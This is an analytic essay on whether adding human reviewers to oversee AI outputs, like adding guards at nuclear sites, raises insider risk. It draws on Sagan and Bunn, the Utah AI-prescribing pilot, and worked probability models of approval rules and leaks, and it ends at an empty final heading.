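# When an Added Guard or Reviewer Is Also an Added Insider

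## What it means to call a reviewer an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to a place, a material, a system or a decision, whether or not they are trustworthy. Guards at a nuclear plant are insiders, and so are bank clerks, system administrators and the inspectors who check on them. The word also covers reviewers, who examine an AI system's output, or the conversation around it, to rate, correct, approve or block it. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at a nuclear site can fail to make it safer, partly because each guard is one more person who could help an attacker. The same reasoning applies to the reviewers that organisations add to make an AI system safer.

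### A second doctor in Utah

Since January 2026, Doctronic has run a pilot in Utah in which an AI system handles prescription renewals. The system verifies the patient's medication, screens for side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and judges whether the drug still works. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce to members of the state's medical licensing board who wanted the pilot suspended.

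According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results, TechTarget reported in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases and, in most of them, thought the first had been wrong to ask. In total, at least one physician agreed with 97% of the renewal recommendations.

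The second physician sees only the cases where the first physician hesitated, so a renewal that the first wrongly approved never gets a second review. The second physician therefore mainly catches excess caution. This is useful, because a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for an unnecessary blood test is also harmed, but it is different from stopping a dangerous prescription. The figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

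The second physician also has access, which here means whatever a reviewer can look at or copy. The pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. A physician who judges a renewal works from the information that the AI system gathered, very likely with the patient's name attached, since a pharmacy needs one. A reviewer who handles enough cases learns a good deal about who in Utah takes which drugs. Oversight does not always need that much access. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), state officials oversee the same system through monthly reports with excerpts from a random sample of cases, and Doctronic must first redact anything that identifies a patient.

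Last, the second physician may hold approval power, meaning the ability to release, block or change an output, alone or with others. The first physician has this power, because in phase one nothing is released without a physician's approval. It is unclear from the Fierce Healthcare account whether the second physician has it too. The second physician's approval might send the prescription to the pharmacy, or it might only be recorded in the pilot's statistics, or the first physician might still have to agree. These arrangements would look much alike to a patient, but they carry quite different risks.

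### Five routes from access to harm

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has some of the most detailed guidance on insiders, defines an insider as someone with authorised access who "could commit, or facilitate the commission of" a harmful act. Because the definition says "could", it covers people who have done nothing wrong. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, first published in 2008 and revised in 2020, includes contractors, vendors, first responders and the regulator's own inspectors among potential insider threats, even though the inspectors' job is to check on others.

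According to the IAEA, insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One of them may be enough. In the agency's example, a manager at headquarters who can hardly get into the plant could issue a counterfeit delivery order that moves material out of it. Similarly, a reviewer with no password to the AI system and no view of its code can still have a button that releases an answer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines insiders more broadly in *Defining Insider Threats*, as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, so a reviewer who left last year still counts.

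Insider threat is the chance that an insider causes harm, and CISA's definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". This harm can come about in five ways, which work differently enough to treat separately.

The word "insider" calls malice to mind. A reviewer with a grievance might copy conversations or approve answers he knows are wrong. CISA notes that many malicious insiders want to "get even" over a missed promotion, a missed bonus or a dismissal.

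An insider can also do these things for a bribe, without any grievance. *Why CISA's New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action*, published by SecurityInfoWatch, describes a breach that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase faced in May 2025, in which criminals had paid overseas support agents to steal customer data. It puts the damage at $400 million. Support agents closely resemble reviewers of chatbot conversations because both jobs require reading customers' records all day.

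Coercion replaces the payment with a threat. The IAEA mentions blackmail and advises sites to encourage staff to report attempts to intimidate them, since the threat may also target a worker's family.

An attacker who uses deception doesn't need the insider's consent. The IAEA uses the term "unwitting insider" for someone whom an attacker uses without that person's knowledge, for instance through a link in an email that seems to come from a colleague. AI has made such tricks easier. In its September 2026 guide update, CISA warned that attackers could use AI-written phishing messages and deepfakes on employees, as Security Today reported in *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). A reviewer might, for example, get a video call in which someone who looks like the head of the clinic asks for a held prescription to go out now.

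Carelessness involves no attacker. CISA's examples include losing a storage device and mistyping an address so that a confidential document goes to a competitor. A reviewer can also be careless by approving something without reading it.

Calling a reviewer an insider describes the position and the access that comes with it, and is not an accusation. Only malice requires a reviewer who wishes harm. Bribery requires one who gives in, and coercion, deception and carelessness can all happen to someone honest and conscientious.

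With bribery, coercion and deception, unlike the other routes, an outsider chooses whom to approach. An attacker facing ten reviewers can pick the one with gambling debts or the one who clicks on links. Each new hire widens that choice a little, even if the new hire is as honest as the rest. Vetting helps against some of this, and the IAEA recommends looking into debts, grievances and dependencies before granting access. It also recommends repeating these checks during employment, because people's circumstances change.

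### Why two brakes beat one

The case for adding people anyway rests on redundancy, which means having more components or people than the task needs, so that one can fail without the whole failing. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes a standard illustration from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*. A car has two brake circuits, and either can stop it. Each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in a hundred, since 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. A third such circuit lowers this to one in a thousand.

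That result assumes that the two circuits fail independently. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Independence means that the second circuit's chance of failing is 1/10 whatever happens to the first. If the second circuit fails half the time when the first does, the brakes fail one time in twenty. If it always fails when the first does, the brakes fail one time in ten, so the second circuit adds no protection.

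Suppose both circuits draw on one reservoir of fluid, and the reservoir runs dry one time in fifty. The brakes now fail about three times in a hundred, and the reservoir causes two of those three failures. A third circuit on the same reservoir lowers the rate to about 2.1 in a hundred, still far above one in a thousand, and adding more circuits can't bring it below two in a hundred. A dry reservoir is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables all the supposedly separate components at once. A common-mode error destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second in case the first leaked, and the cold on the launch pad stiffened both.

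Reviewers also have common sources of failure. Two physicians who judge a renewal from the same AI-gathered record will both miss a drug that the patient forgot to mention and the system failed to ask about. They may have trained on the same guidelines. The same company pays them, and if it wants faster approvals, both will feel that pressure. The same forged instruction can also be sent to both.

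Physicians in the Utah pilot agreed with the AI system about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. They sometimes disagreed with each other, which is some evidence that a second physician brings a partly separate judgement, though both are judging the same record. Disagreement rates cannot reveal errors that everybody shares, because those errors produce no disagreement.

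### Three ways of adding a reviewer

The brake example also assumes that either circuit can stop the car. The equivalent assumption for reviewers is that either one can stop a bad answer. Whether that holds depends on the job the organisation gives the new person, which has three basic versions: they may only see the material, they may be able to approve alone, or they and the first reviewer may both have to approve before anything goes out.

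Take a reviewer who lets a bad answer through one time in ten, and add a second who is just as fallible and fully independent. (The numbers are for illustration.)

| Arrangement | A bad answer goes out when | Bad answers released, per 100 | People who could leak the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | that reviewer approves it | 10 | 1 |
| Add a person who only sees the material | the original reviewer approves it | 10 | 2 |
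| Add a person who can approve alone | either approves it | 19 | 2 |
| Add a person who must also approve | both approve it | 1 | 2 |

The first reviewer wrongly approves 10 of the 100 bad answers and refuses 90. If those 90 then go to a second reviewer who can release them, that reviewer wrongly approves 9 more, for a total of 19. Both reviewers are honest and equally careful, but the number of bad answers released nearly doubles because those the first reviewer refuses get a second chance at approval. In Utah, the rise from 91% to 97% happens the same way if the second physician's approval is enough to send the prescription. The second review may still be worthwhile there, since the state's slides rate the disagreements as generally mild in risk and most of those patients presumably needed their tablets. However, it improves access to medicine without adding any safeguard against a wrong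 renewal.

In the table, a person who only sees the material does no better than the original reviewer because that person is assumed to have no influence. In practice such a person can raise an alarm, which will stop some bad answers if the original reviewer listens. Trainees, auditors and quality raters often work this way. They can leak the material without anyone's help, but they prevent bad answers only if somebody else acts on what they report.

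Requiring both approvals gives the brake result, one in a hundred. It also means that an attacker who wants a bad answer released must bribe, threaten or fool both reviewers, where one would be enough if either could approve alone. But it makes a good answer easier to stop, because either reviewer can block it. A patient's renewal or a client's legal claim can sit in a queue because one person is corrupt, frightened or on holiday.

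Secrecy follows a different rule. A second person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, because either person can give it away. If each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that the secret gets out is very nearly two in a thousand. This holds in all three arrangements. Letting a reviewer see the material or approve alone adds a risk. Requiring the reviewer's approval adds a safeguard, but it also lets one more person see the material being protected.

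Adding an approver avoids further exposure only when that person already knows the protected information. Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to prepare legal claims, comes close to this. According to the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, the system takes a step only when the client has approved it. The client already knows the case, so the approval exposes nothing new, though a client without legal training may not catch much. The expert check came from the founder, Philip Young, who told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking all outputs and that this would not remain viable if the system took off. Hiring a second lawyer to share that work would give another person access to clients' files. Young planned to move to checking a sample of outputs based on risk, as Legal Futures reported in *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Sampling reduces how much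 client information a reviewer sees, but also how many errors the reviewer can catch.

### Weighing the lock against the door

Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good even when that person must approve each answer, which is the best of the three arrangements against bad answers. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a year, of which 100 are bad. If one reviewer lets 10 of those out and two let out 1, the second reviewer prevents nine bad releases a year. If the AI system then improves until it gives one bad answer a year, and the reviewers catch the same share, the second reviewer prevents about one bad release every eleven years but still reads 10,000 private conversations every year. The protection shrinks with the system's error rate, while the exposure depends on how much the reviewer sees and how tempting that material is to others.

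The second reviewer may still be worth adding, depending on how much harm errors and leaks would do. One bad answer may kill a patient, while ten thousand conversations about refills may interest nobody. Or the errors may be trivial and the conversations worth a great deal to a blackmailer. The arithmetic also assumed independence and used invented error and leak rates. With real reviewers, when does the risk of adding one exceed the protection?

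## Sagan's argument about nuclear guards and the replies to it

Sagan asked this question about nuclear guards while American sites were hiring them quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards and patrols at nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, raised its staffing requirements. The number of guards at the country's 67 nuclear sites reportedly rose from 5,000 in 2001 to 8,000 in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Guarding America* (2005), even though the total number of security guards in the country was lower in 2003 than in 1999.

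Sagan found it understandable that leaders respond to a disaster by hiring. They have to show people inside and outside the organisation that they are doing something, and hiring is the simplest thing to do when nobody is sure what went wrong. *Risk Analysis* published his warning against this reaction in 2004, with four commentaries in the same issue.

Sagan described three ways in which adding people can backfire. In shirking, people take less care because they expect others to make up for it. In overcompensation, people take bigger risks because they feel safer. Sagan argues that managers decided to launch Challenger in the cold because they trusted the second O-ring. The third is common-mode error, which includes the case where an added guard is also an added insider.

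### The engine that catches fire

In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Sagan explained common-mode error using the number of engines on a large aircraft. A second engine keeps the aircraft flying if the first one stops, but, like the first, it may also explode or catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way.

Call f the chance that an engine fails during a flight, and c the share of failures that are catastrophic. Each engine then does one of three things. It works, with a chance of 1 − f; it stops quietly, with a chance of (1 − c)f; or it destroys the aircraft, with a chance of cf. An aircraft with n engines arrives safely if no engine destroys it and at least one keeps working. (This assumes that one working engine is enough, and that engines fail independently except when one destroys the rest.)

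The chance that none of the n engines destroys the aircraft is (1 − cf)^n. That still includes the flights on which every engine stops quietly, which also end badly and have a chance of ((1 − c)f)^n. Subtracting them gives:

chance of a safe flight = (1 − cf)^n − ((1 − c)f)^n

This example uses Sagan's value of c = 0.4 and sets f = 0.1, which is far too high for a real engine but keeps the numbers readable. One engine gives 0.96 − 0.06, or 90.0%. Two give 0.9216 − 0.0036, or 91.8%. Three give 0.8847 − 0.0002, or 88.5%, which is worse than one. The table adds two lower values of c.

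| Engines | Safe flights if 1% of failures are catastrophic | If 10% are | If 40% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 96.1% | 84.9% |

For two engines the formula factors into (1 − f)(1 + f(1 − 2c)). Since 1 − f is the chance of a safe flight with one engine, the second engine helps whenever c is below 50%, however reliable the engines are. Sagan's value of 40% is not far below 50%, so the second engine raises the chance of a safe flight by less than two percentage points.

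The third engine is much harder to justify. It saves the aircraft only when the first two have both stopped without a fire, which has a probability of at most f², and it adds a fire risk of cf. At f = 0.1 it helps only if fewer than about 8% of failures are catastrophic, and at f = 0.01 only if fewer than about 1% are. So making engines more reliable weakens the case for adding more of them. This fits Sagan's report that Boeing, given the reliability of modern jet engines, calculated that the 777 would have a lower risk of serious accidents with two engines than with three or more.

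Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that Sagan had overstated the pitfalls. Drawing on service experience with airliner engines, he distinguished two types of related failure. In a cascading failure, one component, such as a burning engine, brings down the others. In the other type, a common external cause affects all of them. A classic case mentioned by Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, seems to be of this second type. An accident to a DC-10 destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three of its hydraulic lines.

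Yellman's distinction between external causes and cascading failures is more useful here than his complaint about emphasis. When an external cause can disable every component, as with the brakes' shared reservoir, adding components eventually stops improving safety but doesn't reduce it. A fourth hydraulic line through the same piece of fuselage, for example, wouldn't have helped, but it wouldn't have caused the accident either. If failures can cascade, adding components can reduce safety, because each new one could cause all the others to fail. Among guards, a forged order that sends the whole shift to the wrong gate is an external cause, while a guard who works for the attackers can start a cascade.

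### Where a guard is unlike an engine

One disloyal guard, like one burning engine, may be enough to cause a disaster. A guard who falls asleep only stops helping, but one who has changed sides can make the loyal guards fail too, by switching off an alarm, letting the attackers in or turning his weapon on the people beside him. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. The chance of having a disloyal guard also rises with each hire, as the chance of a fire rises with each engine. If one guard in a hundred were disloyal (an invented figure, and surely too high), a force of five would have a 4.9% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty would have an 18.2% chance.

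But attackers, unlike a fire, can choose their moment. If they have an insider among the guards, they will come when he is on duty, so the risk depends on how many guards the site employs, while the defence depends on how many are on shift. Staffing one post around the clock takes a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, because a week has 168 hours. The increase after 2001 took the average American nuclear site from about 75 guards to about 119, or very roughly from 18 on duty at any time to 28. That put about ten more defenders on site on a given night, but gave attackers about 44 more people they could try to recruit.

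Unlike engines, guards can also watch and resist each other. A guard may notice that a colleague has started asking about alarm codes, or may shoot back if a colleague attacks. In the engine formula, c is the same no matter how many engines there are. For guards, this is probably the weakest assumption in the comparison.

Another assumption is that a single working engine saves the flight. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) concluded that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security. He wanted a risk-informed approach to terrorism, which generally means working out which attacks are likely, and how bad each would be, before choosing measures. In *How a System Backfires*, a simulation study of Sagan's ideas, Ghaffarzadegan summarises one of Apostolakis's doubts, which is that a guard can't necessarily do the required job alone. A guard who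 needs others to do the job is not redundant in the way a spare tyre is, because the spare can do everything the flat one did.

Apostolakis is right about the first few guards, and his objection raises the best number to have. But if one traitor is enough to ruin everything, adding guards still eventually does more harm than good. On the same figures, 10% of guards fail and 40% of those failures are catastrophic. If the site needs at least three working guards, two can never hold it, three hold it 72.9% of the time, four 83.1% and five 81.4%. The fourth guard helps by serving as a spare, but from the fifth onwards each guard adds more danger than cover.

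### Five guards and twenty guards

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the longest of the four commentaries, argued that whether one traitor is enough depends on how many loyal guards are around him. Bunn, who worked on nuclear security at Harvard, agreed with Sagan that it is wrong to treat guards as backups that don't affect each other. He thought the same problem arises in virtually any system where someone must decide how many people to assign to a task critical to safety or security.

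Bunn also added to Sagan's list of dangers. A site can put more guards on duty by making the existing ones work longer hours, which creates no new insiders but leaves the old ones tired and perhaps resentful. A company worried about its profits may hold down pay and benefits as the force grows, so that guards feel less valued. When many sites have to hire quickly, they compete for the same recruits, accept people they would once have rejected, check backgrounds less thoroughly and cut training. Bunn cites interviews and other evidence from the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, that all of this was happening at some power plants after the NRC ordered extra security.

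Weaker vetting makes matters worse than the engine formula implies, because the formula gives every engine the same chance of catching fire. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the original 5,000 guards was disloyal, and three in 1,000 of the 3,000 hired in a rush. The force grows by 60%, and the number of disloyal guards goes from five to fourteen. (These rates are invented too.)

Thorough checks would narrow that gap, but they work best against people with incriminating records, and the most dangerous applicants may have none. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Irish Republican Army saw recruits without criminal records as ideal for certain missions, and that American officials describe similar preferences at Al Qaeda.

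After strengthening Sagan's case, Bunn considered the advantage of a larger force in a gunfight. If five guards face three attackers and one guard is a traitor, the fight becomes four against four, and the guards are in serious trouble. With twenty guards and one traitor, it is nineteen against four, and the attackers would need eight or nine traitors to make the numbers roughly even. The larger force is therefore much safer in a gunfight, although it is more likely to contain a traitor.

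A disloyal guard can also do harm without starting a gunfight, by carrying a little nuclear material out in his lunch box or letting a thief through a door that nobody else is watching. The larger force has no advantage in numbers against this kind of harm, and at the invented rate of one disloyal guard in a hundred, it is almost four times as likely to include one. Bunn's argument works only when loyal colleagues can still respond after the traitor acts. It fails for secrets, because a reviewer who copies a client's file has already done the harm, however many honest colleagues he has.

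Bunn's next argument partly fills this gap. A two-person rule requires two people to take part in an act, and a small force may not have enough people to apply it wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Keeping two guards at one post day and night takes at least nine people working ordinary hours, while keeping one there takes five. A larger force has enough people to do this. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule.

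Under a two-person rule, the added people are the safeguard, because a thief needs two accomplices at the same post, or one accomplice and an inattentive partner. The benefit depends on how the site uses its new guards. Ten recruits who each patrol alone with a key to the vault add ten people who could empty it. If the site instead pairs those recruits with the existing keyholders and lets no keyholder enter alone, fewer people than before could empty the vault by themselves.

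The size of a guard force can also affect whether guards fight. Guards at some American plants had said that terrorists would hopelessly outgun them and that they and their colleagues would probably run. Bunn thought they would be much more likely to fight if the force were strong enough to win. Each guard would then become more effective as the force grew, whereas shirking would make each guard less effective.

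### Redrawing the curve

Some of these effects counteract others, and Bunn pointed out that no public data existed on how strong any of them is at a given force size. He showed how much this matters by redrawing Sagan's curve for shirking.

Sagan started with a lone guard who is 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Two guards are then 60% effective each, three are 45% effective each, and six are 0% effective. The numbers seem to come from research on crime. According to Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe*, a summary of Sagan's paper for fund managers, a lone witness calls the police 75% of the time, and each added witness makes any one of them 15% less likely to call.

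Bunn kept the 75% and the 15% but multiplied by 0.85 for each added guard instead of subtracting 0.15. He also tried 0.95. The table shows all three versions, assuming that the force succeeds if at least one guard does. This is the rule from the brake example, and it reproduces Bunn's figures.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
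| 2 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 85.2% | 99.8% |
| 15 | 0% | 70.0% | 99.9% |

With subtraction, the best force has two guards, and a force of six protects a site no better than having no guards. That can't be right for real sites. Many around the world have large guard forces, and Bunn took this as a sign that people with experience of securing such sites don't believe guards become useless after the first few, so he found multiplication more plausible.

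If each added guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force's overall effectiveness never reaches zero, but a large force still performs poorly. Effectiveness falls to 70% at fifteen guards, where Bunn's chart ends, and the same formula puts it below 20% at thirty. A site with 28 guards on duty would therefore be safer with far fewer. With a multiplier of 0.95, the same 28 guards would make the site almost perfectly safe. Whether to reduce the force thus depends on whether each added guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 5% or by 15%, and Bunn had no data to choose between them.

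Bunn also drew a curve for a large site where a lone guard is only 10% effective. Each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, after which individual effectiveness declines slowly. On this curve, three guards together succeed 37% of the time and nine succeed almost always, though each of the nine is still only 43% effective. At such a site, stopping at two or three guards because of Sagan's curve would be a serious mistake.

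Applying the witness figures to guards is a stretch, because witnesses are often strangers to each other with no duty to act, while guards have posts, training and supervisors. Still, professionals do shirk, even around nuclear weapons. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan recalls that in August 2007 a bomber accidentally carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because everyone assumed that someone else would check what kind of missiles they were. The incident doesn't show how much each extra guard adds to shirking.

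The share of guards who are disloyal is just as uncertain. Sagan said that it is often hard to know when to stop adding safeguards, because the probability of very rare events is hard to predict. He and Bunn later worked together on the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), which describes serious insider problems as relatively rare. When betrayals are that rare, a clean record is weak evidence that guards are loyal. A site with 119 guards accumulates 2,380 guard-years in twenty years. If one guard in 2,000 betrayed their site each year, about three such sites in ten would still have no betrayals in that time.

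Bunn concluded that Sagan was warning about larger guard forces, not recommending against them. Sagan's arguments are a reason to think carefully before changing the size of a guard force. Sagan acknowledged that they don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding guards.

### Guards who are there only on paper

Two other commentators doubted that the number of guards was the main concern. Westrum (2004), in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, argued that numbers alone guarantee little and that somebody should assess each plant's culture. He wanted support for plants with what he called a "generative" culture, broadly one where people pass on bad news and others act on it. He thought many nuclear installations were far from generative and that more guards would be unlikely to improve them much.

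According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, thought that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe. Carroll suggested considering both the logic by which people design a system and the logic by which they operate it, which can easily differ. For example, a designer may put two guards at a door in case one fails, but in operation one guard may leave because the other is there.

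Norman agreed with Sagan's three reasons and added that when security gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers defeat it. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and keep long passwords written down within reach. He doubted that training would solve this, since the best and most motivated people do it too. A second guard who has to countersign every delivery may therefore add less protection than planned if the staff find a way to bring in urgent deliveries without him.

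These points concern how much loyal guards contribute, and so how much protection a site gets in return for the risk that an added guard may be a traitor. They don't dispute that risk. Bunn's hope that colleagues will catch a disloyal guard also depends on what the loyal guards contribute. If nobody at a plant acts on warnings, a guard who reports a colleague's odd behavior will achieve nothing, and the site will have added insiders without watching them any better.

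### Effective against whom?

Bunn's more basic objection was that curves of effectiveness leave out the enemy. A force that is highly effective against three well-armed attackers may be hopeless against ten. A curve drawn for three attackers will flatten near 100% and make further guards look pointless, even though the site could use them against a larger attack.

Regulators deal with this by setting a design basis threat, the size and capability of attack that a site must be able to defeat. American nuclear weapons facilities have a larger one than power plants, and some lower-risk sites have none. Bunn calls this decision inevitably political, because it balances what operators must pay for security against how much risk of an unstoppably large attack society must accept.

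Before 2001, according to press reports, American nuclear power plants had to be ready for only three attackers. Danielle Brian (2004), executive director of the Project On Government Oversight, complained about this in a speech at an NRC conference, saying that the intelligence community generally expected terrorists to attack with a squad, which in American special forces means 12 to 14 people. The NRC raised the requirement in April 2003. It keeps the new figure secret, but Bunn cites reports that it was still far smaller than the four teams of four or five who struck on 11 September.

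Whether a twentieth guard is a good addition therefore depends on the design basis threat. He adds almost nothing to the defence against three attackers and might help them, but the site may badly need him against fourteen. The calculation should also include insiders, since three attackers with a guard's help are a different threat from three without it. Some threats give no reason to hire guards at all because, as the Congressional Research Service observed, no number of guards could be expected to stop a hijacked airliner or a remote cyberattack on a plant's safety systems.

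American officials use two main methods to judge whether a site can defeat its design basis threat. One is computer modelling. A widely used program called ASSESS estimates the guards' chance of winning a battle from data on past fights between small military units. It was not designed to model the ways Sagan says guards might become less effective as their numbers grow, so, as Bunn says, it predictably finds that more guards are better.

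The other method is the mock attack, in which one team tries to break into the site and the guards try to stop it, both using weapons similar to those in laser tag. Bunn proposed using these exercises to compare guard forces of different sizes, then using the results in the computer models. Real battles with terrorists are too rare to show how a force's size affects its performance, but exercises happen regularly. He wanted teams independent of the guards to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk.

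Bunn accepted that exercises have a weakness, because the guards know when the test is happening and that it is only a test. A guard who shirks on an ordinary night may be alert during the test. Disloyalty is even harder to study this way. Testers could ask one guard to play the traitor, first in a force of five and then in a force of twenty, and measure how much damage one insider does in each. But because they would have chosen the traitor, they couldn't learn from the exercise how often real guards change sides.

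## Calculations and simulations of adding people

Exercises can't show how often guards change sides, but arithmetic can show what would follow from any given rate. Suppose that n people know a secret and that each has a chance p of giving it away in a given year, whether through malice, a bribe, a threat, a trick or carelessness. One person keeps the secret with a chance of 1 − p. If they behave independently, all n keep it with a chance of (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them leaks it is:

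1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance of a leak is 9.6% for ten people, 50% for 69 and 63% for a hundred. Each newcomer adds almost one percentage point in a small group and less in a large one, but only because somebody in the large group has probably leaked the secret already.

### Ten reviewers and three approval rules

The same formula applies when any one reviewer can release an output. Suppose an organisation has ten reviewers, each with a 1% chance (an invented figure) of being willing to release a harmful output for a bribe. The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the approval rule.

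| Who must approve the output | Chance that the attacker can get it released |
|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 9.6% |
| Any two of the ten | 0.43% |
| Two whom the organisation draws at random for each output | 0.01% |

When any two of the ten reviewers can approve, and each has a 1% chance of being corruptible, the attacker fails if no reviewer is corruptible (90.438%) or exactly one is (9.135%). The attacker therefore has a 0.427% chance of success. Random assignment lowers that chance to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, because the two assigned reviewers must both be corruptible, whereas an attacker who can choose the reviewers needs any one of the 45 possible pairs to be corruptible.

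The 0.01% figure applies to a single attempt. If two of the ten reviewers are corrupt, one draw in 45 picks them both, so an attacker who submits a hundred versions of the same request has an 89% chance of getting that pair at least once. Random assignment therefore needs a limit on resubmission. Random assignment also makes it easier to block a good output, because either member of the chosen pair can do so. Under the any-two rule, an attacker would have to corrupt nine of the ten reviewers to block it.

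The choice among the three rules doesn't affect secrecy if all ten reviewers can open the material. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6%. Random assignment helps only if the system also hides each case from the eight reviewers who weren't drawn, which lowers the chance that a particular case leaks to 2.0%. The chance that some reviewer leaks something is still 9.6%, but each reviewer has seen only about a fifth of the cases.

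Computer scientists who design storage systems balance similar risks. *Beyond Just Data Privacy* (Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina, 2007) builds storage schemes from two operations, copying and splitting. Copying gives several people the whole secret, so it survives if some of them lose it, but any of them can leak it. Splitting gives each person a piece that is useless without the others, so a thief needs every piece, but losing a single piece destroys the secret. In one of the paper's examples, Bob holds an encryption key, and Alice and Carol each hold data that only his key can unlock. Each person's store has a one in four chance of being broken into and a one in four chance of being destroyed. The table compares this scheme with simpler ones at the same odds.

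| Scheme | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds everything | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Three people each hold a full copy | 57.8% | 1.6% |
| Three people hold pieces, and all three pieces are necessary | 1.6% | 57.8% |
| Bob's key, plus Alice's or Carol's data | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Three people hold pieces, and any two are enough | 15.6% | 15.6% |

Only the two-of-three scheme does better than a single holder on both theft and loss. The table also describes three reviewers under different k-of-n approval rules, if theft stands for releasing a bad answer and loss for blocking a good one.

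The comparison does not hold for access. A piece of an encryption key is meaningless on its own, but a reviewer has to read a prescription record to judge it, and half a record may not be enough. Levitin, Hausken and colleagues (2012), in *Data survivability vs. security in information systems*, studied data that becomes usable only once someone has gathered every block. Reviewers rarely handle data like that, because even one page of a medical file can embarrass a patient.

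### When to stop adding reviewers

Since each reviewer who must approve an output adds both protection and exposure, there is a best number to have. All the figures in the following example are invented. A service produces one harmful output a year. Each reviewer misses it with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and it gets out only if all of them miss it. A missed output costs 100. Each reviewer sees everything and leaks it with probability 0.01 a year, and a leak costs 1,000. With n reviewers, the expected loss is:

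100 × 0.3^n + 1,000 × (1 − 0.99^n)

| Reviewers | Expected cost of misses | Expected cost of leaks | Total | Total if a leak costs only 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 39.4 | 40.2 | 8.7 |

Two reviewers are best. The third prevents misses worth 6.3 but adds 9.8 in expected leaks. The organisation should keep adding reviewers while the next one prevents more expected loss than he or she creates, and stop at the first who doesn't. In symbols, if m is the chance of a miss, H the cost of a missed output and K the cost of a leak, then someone who already has n reviewers should add another only if:

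m^n × (1 − m) × H > p × (1 − p)^n × K

The left side shrinks by 70% with each reviewer and the right side by only 1%, so once a reviewer fails this test, every later one fails it too. Including salaries would increase the right side, so the organisation would stop adding reviewers sooner.

The last column shows the effect of redaction. If removing names and addresses cuts the cost of a leak from 1,000 to 200, the best number of reviewers rises to three, and the expected loss falls from 28.9 to 8.6. Redaction may also hide something a reviewer needs, but even if it raised each reviewer's chance of a miss from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected loss with five reviewers would be 12.9, less than half the loss without redaction.

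Nobody knows p, each reviewer's chance of a leak, precisely, but an error of a factor of ten in either direction moves the best number of reviewers by only two. The best number is two if p is 0.01 and four if p is 0.001. If p is 0.1, the best number is zero, because even the first reviewer adds more in expected leaks than he or she saves. A change of two is large when the best number is itself only two, but a rough estimate of p can still rule out a team of twenty who all read everything.

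### Shared mistakes

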